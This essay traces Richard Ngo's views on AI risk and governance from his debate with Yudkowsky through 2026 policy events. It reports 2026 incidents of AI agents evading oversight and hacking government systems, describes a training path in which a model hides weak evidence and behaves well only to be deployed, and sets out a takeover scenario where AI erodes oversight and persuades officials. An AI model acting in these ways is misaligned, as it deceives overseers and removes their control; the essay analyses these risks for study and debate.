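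Smuggling is another problem, since controlling where chips are made does not determine where they end up. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that December about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about it.

### What nuclear weapons suggest

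Ngo suggested that if Yudkowsky had lived in the 1930s, he would have called the actual history of nuclear weapons "insanely optimistic". Someone at the time might have predicted that within thirty years people could build a bomb in their back yard and governments could not stop them. Ngo admitted that he could not have given a good counterargument. But once people understood how uranium enrichment worked, they could make much better plans for arms control. He thought people would similarly discover ways to control AI as they learned more about it, and pointed out that limits on computing power had seemed far less promising before modern machine learning.

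Yudkowsky agreed that the world had handled nuclear weapons surprisingly well. He thought this was because many countries can't mine uranium, centrifuges were hard to build, and nobody has an incentive to start a nuclear war. He added that bombs did not "produce streams of gold" and then ignite the atmosphere when someone turned the stream up past an unknown point. He did not accept that a complicated technology is easier to govern because it has more parts to regulate.

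Ngo objected that nuclear power is in many ways a source of wealth too. Yudkowsky answered that a power station has no dial that produces more wealth the further it is turned, until it destroys the world at some unmarked setting. Ngo accepted that AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons because it is so much more useful.

Shulman made a less encouraging comparison, to the treaty on biological weapons. It had no means of verification, he said, because the great powers did not care much about those weapons. In the equivalent for AI, countries would sign a pleasant statement of safety principles and then keep building AGI dangerously. Yudkowsky found this "INCREDIBLY PLAUSIBLE".

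### How much governments had done by late 2026

Ngo thought it likely that governments and society would put as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into fighting COVID. He thought an effort as large as the one against climate change was plausible but unlikely. He believed Yudkowsky expected very little effort.

Ngo's main reason was that people would discover increasingly compelling examples of misaligned AI. Problems become easier to understand, publicise and solve as they get closer, and he thought this was why so many past predictions of doom had failed. He recommended preparing to find and publicise such examples, though he had no strong opinion on how compelling they would be. This can only work if AI fails in an alarming but survivable way before it fails catastrophically.

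The first part of this has happened. On 16 September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate about "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents". The letter, published by ARI (2026), one of the signatories, refers to AI models that escaped human oversight and committed cybersecurity crimes. The groups asked for binding government safety standards. Several of them, such as the Future of Life Institute, already worked on AI risk, so the signatures from Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies are better evidence that the concern had spread.

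The White House had started to act before that summer's incidents. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that a June order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. A second order and an agreement with the industry followed in late September. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. By then the incidents had reached government agencies. Nextgov, which published Robles's article, also reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

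In October, Conner (2026) described the result as licensing in practice, under a framework the administration had not published (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*). That is a large change for a government opposed to regulation, but outsiders can hardly judge how competent it is.

Congress had passed none of the main bills. Eleven AI bills got through committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. By 4 December there were three serious proposals on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. As Hashim and colleagues explain, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

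- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to one of Ngo's policies. It would let the government limit how fast an AI's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. But Ngo had imagined the US and China enforcing limits on autonomy together, and the act would bind only companies under American law. The act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

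The US and China have agreed on much less. In September they decided to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a communication channel for serious incidents. It is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November the US Treasury secretary announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how this will work. That same week Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to the headline of *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety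 cooperation* (Euronews, 2026).

So far this looks more like Shulman's unenforced statement of principles than any of Ngo's three policies, although a working incident channel could still prevent a crisis. The total effort is also much smaller than the response to COVID, when governments closed schools and businesses and helped bring new vaccines into use within about a year. Ngo gave no date for his forecast, so it may still come true.

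Yudkowsky's prediction that there would be no vast shift in popular and elite opinion against AI has not held up perfectly either. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll in which American voters wanted the next president to support slowing AI down. Together with the new bills, the poll suggests that opinion can move further than he expected, though one poll in one country is not the worldwide shift he had in mind.

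### Ngo's revised estimate

Ngo ended the document less hopeful about governments than when the debate began. Even allowing for the effect of visible failures, he thought the policies he had in mind required too much competent use of power to justify his earlier optimism. He had also found Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he expected. Overall, he believed the risk was higher than he had previously thought. He gave no number and expected his views to remain unsettled while he looked into specific policies.

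So Ngo became more worried mainly from trying to work out for himself what governments would have to do, and less from Yudkowsky's central argument about how AI systems reason.

Ngo still lacked specific plans in the later conversation. He said that producing them was in some sense his full-time job, but that he was well behind people who had worked on governance for longer. Soares then named two large remaining disagreements. The first was whether "deep generality" is a good concept, and in particular whether AI systems would acquire it in practice and quickly become dangerous as a result. The second was how easily people could end the period of danger using politics or safer AI alone. Soares suspected that the second would have to wait until Ngo had thought more about governance strategies, and was interested in making more progress on deep generality in the meantime.

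## How Ngo's stated views changed from 2022 to 2026

Ngo's basic case for worrying about AI is older than the debate. He made it in a 2020 report, *AGI safety from first principles*, as an argument in four steps:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with human goals.
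4. They will then gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo called this the "second species" argument, because humans would share the world with something more capable than themselves. The argument depends on a notion of intelligence that he admitted was vague. In March 2022 he told Filan that his definition of AGI, which relied on the same notion, was not very precise either.

### A path to catastrophe through ordinary training

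The four steps do not specify how developers would train such an AI. In 2021 Ngo thought most of the danger came from open-ended RL. In 2022 he described another route in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which he wrote with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers train a large model to predict text and other data. They then tune it by reinforcement learning on many computer tasks, with rewards that depend on human judgments.
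2. The judges make mistakes, so some bad behaviour earns a high reward. For example, a model that writes research reports may score better if it hides weak evidence.
3. The model learns that it is an AI in training and roughly how people check its work. Ngo and his co-authors call this *situational awareness*. The model can now hide evidence only where it expects nobody to look.
4. The model starts to plan towards goals of its own. These may be the wrong goals, because the judges kept rewarding the wrong thing or because the model came to value the reward itself.
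5. As the model becomes more capable, its goals extend far beyond the tasks it trained on.
6. Power helps with most goals of that size. The model may therefore behave well in training so that people will deploy it, and its good behaviour then tells them little about its goals.

This moves the danger to the two training methods that had worried Ngo less in 2021. In the terms he used then, the model gets self-supervised training followed by task-based RL. He and his co-authors chose this combination because companies were using it for their most capable models. They gave no probability for the outcome, so Ngo may still have thought open-ended RL was worse. But his explanation of how a model could develop long-term ambitions no longer depended on long-term rewards.

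The ambitions now come from the fifth step, which has the weakest support. It relies largely on an analogy with humans, who evolved in small groups and now pursue wealth or fame worldwide. Experimenters can catch a model exploiting its reward, and Ngo and his co-authors added more direct evidence of bad behaviour when they revised the paper in 2025. It is much harder to show that a model has a goal beyond its current task.

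### Leaving OpenAI

Ngo still worked at OpenAI when he wrote that paper. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had contacted him on Facebook, looking for an in-house futurist. In an interview from around early 2026 on Manifold, physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Ngo said that he met Altman regularly and had a lot of intellectual freedom in the job.

Ngo left OpenAI in November 2024. In his farewell message he wrote that OpenAI seemed on track to make AGI, but that he had gradually realised how hard it was to help make it go well. In 2026 he said the "main catalyst" was the breakup of the team led by Miles Brundage, after which he could have stayed but with much less freedom in his research. He said he didn't deserve much credit for leaving. The two accounts are compatible, though only the earlier one is about the danger of AI.

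Ngo has also become harsher about why he joined OpenAI. In his summer 2026 essay *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, he says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of his motivation. He also found that he had once downvoted a post about the lack of criticism of AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. These motives may help explain why he wrote in 2021 about what governments should do but so little about what OpenAI should do, though they don't make any of his arguments from that year wrong.

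### Timelines and the size of the risk

After the 2021 debate, Ngo thought the risk was higher than he had before, but he didn't give a number, and he still doesn't. He told Manifold that the probability of doom is "pretty ill-defined". People disagree, for instance, about whether uploading a mind to a computer counts as death. He compared the problem to that of someone in 1500, who could not have forecast the date of the Industrial Revolution without knowing what it would be. He thinks that understanding doom well enough to give it a probability would be about half the work of preventing it.

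He also rejected Hsu's description of catastrophe as a "tail risk", an unlikely disaster in a world that otherwise carries on as normal. Ngo expects the world to become very strange in almost any case, and says this could go well or badly. When the interviewers said he sounded optimistic, he replied that the extreme scenarios were plausible too. He sometimes wonders whether he should sound more pessimistic to get his view across, but says he is "just a fairly happy guy". His cheerful tone is therefore poor evidence that he thinks the risk has fallen, and nothing he said in 2026 shows that his estimate has changed since 2021.

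Ngo's view of Yudkowsky's argument has changed less than his tone might suggest. He now calls its core claim, that people should be extremely careful when they build something smarter than themselves, "very solid". But he still thinks the argument isn't detailed enough to support much confidence about what will happen. He also criticizes Yudkowsky's method of assigning probabilities to hypotheses and updating them on evidence, because he thinks nearly all the hard work lies in coming up with the right hypothesis, which perhaps nobody has done yet.

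Ngo's expectations about when AGI will arrive have shifted back and forth. His conversation with Yudkowsky about nanotechnology made AGI seem further away. GPT-4 and the first reasoning models then led him to talk about things becoming "pretty crazy within a decade". By the time of the Manifold interview, he expected progress to be a little slower, because reliability was proving harder to achieve than people had expected. An AI that runs a company, for example, must act sensibly for months while clever people try to cheat it out of its money.

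Ngo prefers to measure progress by the length of the tasks an AI can do as well as a person, such as ten seconds, a day or a month. He expected this length to rise gradually over the next 10 to 15 years. It seems to be rising faster, at least for software, since agents now work alone for weeks, although few of them face people trying to cheat them. Ngo has not become more alarmed. In *Pragmatism and Pessimization* he says he doesn't expect AI to improve itself explosively through better software alone, and suggests that many researchers should panic less about short timelines.

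### Governments and the concentration of power

The biggest change concerns what Ngo wants people to do. In 2021 he hoped that alarming examples of misaligned AI would push governments to act, and he recommended publicising them. In *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), the first essay in the same series, he names four current strategies that seem likely to repeat past mistakes:

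- Persuading the US government to take AGI much more seriously.
- Doing alignment research that closely resembles work on making AI more capable, especially building AI systems to do alignment research.
- Trusting Anthropic too much, as people had once trusted OpenAI.
- Giving up clear thinking about politics in order to conform.

He left the full case against these for a later essay, but he gave part of a reason for the first in the Manifold interview. Some campaigners warn about terrorists making biological weapons with AI because officials find that danger easy to understand. Ngo objects that the obvious response to terrorists is to concentrate power. He says this could be the worst response if the real danger is an AI taking over, because the AI would then have only one place to seize.

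The catastrophe he now finds most plausible follows the same logic. In it, a bitter internal conflict, such as the one between Republicans and Democrats, leads people to use AI throughout the government. The AI systems gradually reduce human oversight, weaken computer security and persuade the officials who remain. They end up controlling most important policies, perhaps without any single moment when people lose control. In 2021, by contrast, several of the policies he listed needed the US and China to act together. He now thinks the two countries' interests don't clash very fundamentally, and that America's internal divisions may be harder to overcome.

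Ngo still expects people to become more and more frightened of AI and political will to build up, but he now doubts whether it will go in a good direction. The events of 2026 fit this view fairly well, since pressure for regulation grew but the White House's licensing rules are unpublished and controlled by a few officials.

Silence also has drawbacks. One commenter on *A retrospective of AI alignment* asked how far people should go to avoid hastening what they fear, and whether they should refuse to discuss superintelligence publicly at all. Another replied that people should simply say true things and not hide their views. That seems right, and it would still let people warn the government honestly. It is hard to see who besides the government could restrain a company that doesn't share their concerns.

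Ngo does not oppose a pause in AI development. He told Manifold that a pause would be a great idea if someone could design a mechanism that handles so much power without becoming corrupt, though he is more interested in less blunt measures. By the summer he was praising the movement to pause or stop AI for its courage, while doubting that it could tell which plans would lead towards dictatorship. Shulman has argued that people should save a pause for later, when it would achieve more. Ngo is sceptical because he distrusts most arguments about the best moment to do something. He compares such reasoning to that of an investor who sees a bubble and plans to sell just before it bursts.

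His political interests have also led him to consider the opinions AI models express, which his 2021 document did not discuss. The introduction to an early Anthropic paper on testing its models for harm listed six types of harmful output, and Ngo counts three of them, including reinforcing social biases, as plainly ideological. He says this has made him much more sympathetic to Elon Musk's aim of building a "maximum truth-seeking AI". But calling those categories ideological is itself a political judgment, and Ngo admits it is hard to trace which people or techniques made the models biased.

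### Alignment research that speeds up AI

*Pragmatism and Pessimization* is mainly a history of how people who wanted to make AI safe helped make it powerful. Ngo's central example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind of answers those people prefer. Christiano and others worked on RLHF as a first step towards methods like iterated amplification. It then became part of ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI.

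Ngo finds the same pattern at the other leading companies. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind and helped start work on its first large language model. He then led work on a chatbot that Ngo considers important for Google's Gemini. Anthropic's first paper was about building a general language assistant, which the company described as a way to "tackle alignment directly".

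Christiano replied that RLHF was not very important for ChatGPT, because training on examples of good conversations would have had a similar effect. Ngo cited OpenAI's finding in response that its raters preferred a model trained with RLHF to a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger. Barnes pointed out that OpenAI had trained the smaller model to please the same raters, which probably exaggerates the difference. Ngo thought this was plausible but not decisive.

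Some of these researchers also argued that progress now would prevent an *overhang*, a stock of unused resources that could cause a sudden jump later. Ngo remembers Altman using this argument to support developing better algorithms before computing power became too plentiful. Altman then tried to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would make computing power more plentiful, and Ngo concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman may have changed his mind. But Ngo is right that people used this argument to justify speeding up nearly every input to AI, which left little to slow AI down later.

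Ngo criticizes the researchers for planning to advance alignment more than capabilities and then doing the opposite. He argues that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their goals should not have great power, but he does not claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world. He concluded that people should give up on "alignment research" as a rallying cry, although he still considers the alignment problem real and extremely important.

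The most detailed reply came from the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI when people can't easily check its output. He accepted that he was following much the same policy as Christiano, and that he should change it if the results had been bad. But he thought Ngo had assumed the benefits were close to zero. He argued that today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, that they write out reasoning people can monitor, and that they are useful for work that is hard to grade. He thought alignment research deserved some of the credit.

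Ngo replied that many things had gone better than expected, but mostly through luck. He would not compare the actual history with one in which this research had never happened, because he thinks nobody can do that reliably. That is reasonable, but it also limits his own argument. He makes a strong case that alignment researchers sped up AI, but his history leaves open whether the world would be safer if they had not done this research. Another commenter suggested that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment. If so, there may have been no better option, and the poor ratio is not evidence of a mistake.

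Two of Ngo's criticisms contradict what he believed in 2021. He thought then that iterated amplification would reduce the risk, but he now broadly agrees with Yudkowsky that it hides the hard part of the problem in the interactions between the AI assistants. He had also hoped that AI would make a breakthrough in alignment research. He now opposes the push to automate that research because the skills it needs are so similar to those needed to make AI more capable. He thinks such a programme could easily have invented reasoning models if it had started a few years earlier.

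The researcher from Anthropic defended the plan, arguing that each generation of AI would help people make the next one safe, as long as it did not take over, did not sabotage the work and was good enough to be useful. Ngo answered that people have no reliable way to tell how close an AI is to taking over, so the plan would appear to work until it failed. He suggested a stricter test, that an AI should not gain more power for itself than people gain by using it, but he had no way to measure that either.

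Ngo wants researchers to act as if many others will copy them, to state publicly what would change their minds and to be willing to give up money or influence. A member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague said his group had made this kind of sacrifice in 2023, when it chose not to publish its ideas for making language models more capable. He said people get no credit for holding back, and that the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money until 2026. He added that people admire Daniel Kokotajlo for leaving OpenAI and warning about it, but would hardly have heard of him if he had never joined. Ngo said he was trying to influence a small number of people, not the whole field. He also conceded that his own prestige and money from OpenAI should make readers more sceptical of his advice.

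### The case for theory

Ngo now promotes science that aims at deep understanding and is done by people with integrity, rather than "alignment research". He is most excited about *agent foundations*, MIRI's old field, which is the attempt to work out a theory of intelligent agents from subjects such as probability and game theory. Ngo wants to use such a theory to align neural networks that other people will build anyway, whereas MIRI had once hoped to use it to build its own AGI.

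In his own work, Ngo treats an intelligent agent as a group of smaller agents with different goals, which form alliances and come into conflict, as when a person wants to sleep but keeps reading. He thinks AI models may have similar conflicts. Training a model towards one set of values can make it easier to bring out the opposite set, and he compares this to political parties that take up positions because their opponents reject them. He calls the comparison a loose analogy that he hopes to make precise.

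Ngo says he started with very different research and came to see agent foundations as increasingly important, for reasons that are hard to convey. Some of the people who know the field best do not share his hopes. An early contributor to one of its better-known results, about programs that cooperate after reading each other's code, called the field an extremely fun area of mathematics with little connection to the AIs that companies are developing. Wei Dai, a longtime critic of MIRI's strategy, objected when Ngo praised the early community's clear thinking, because MIRI had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team and perhaps only one philosopher. Ngo replied that this plan at least "failed gracefully", because its first step was to understand agents and MIRI never got past that step.

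Another commenter thought intelligence was probably too messy for a theory like those in physics. Ngo answered that physics and biology had also looked too messy before Newton and Darwin. But he chose two fields that did find such a theory, and he admitted that some never have. The researcher from Anthropic argued that Ngo overestimates how well anyone can recognise progress by argument alone, and that useful applications are a good way to tell real insights from illusions. Ngo had raised a similar objection in 2021, when he asked Yudkowsky what his theory had successfully predicted. Agent foundations researchers still have no good answer to that question, and Ngo's multi-agent theory is too new for him to have one.
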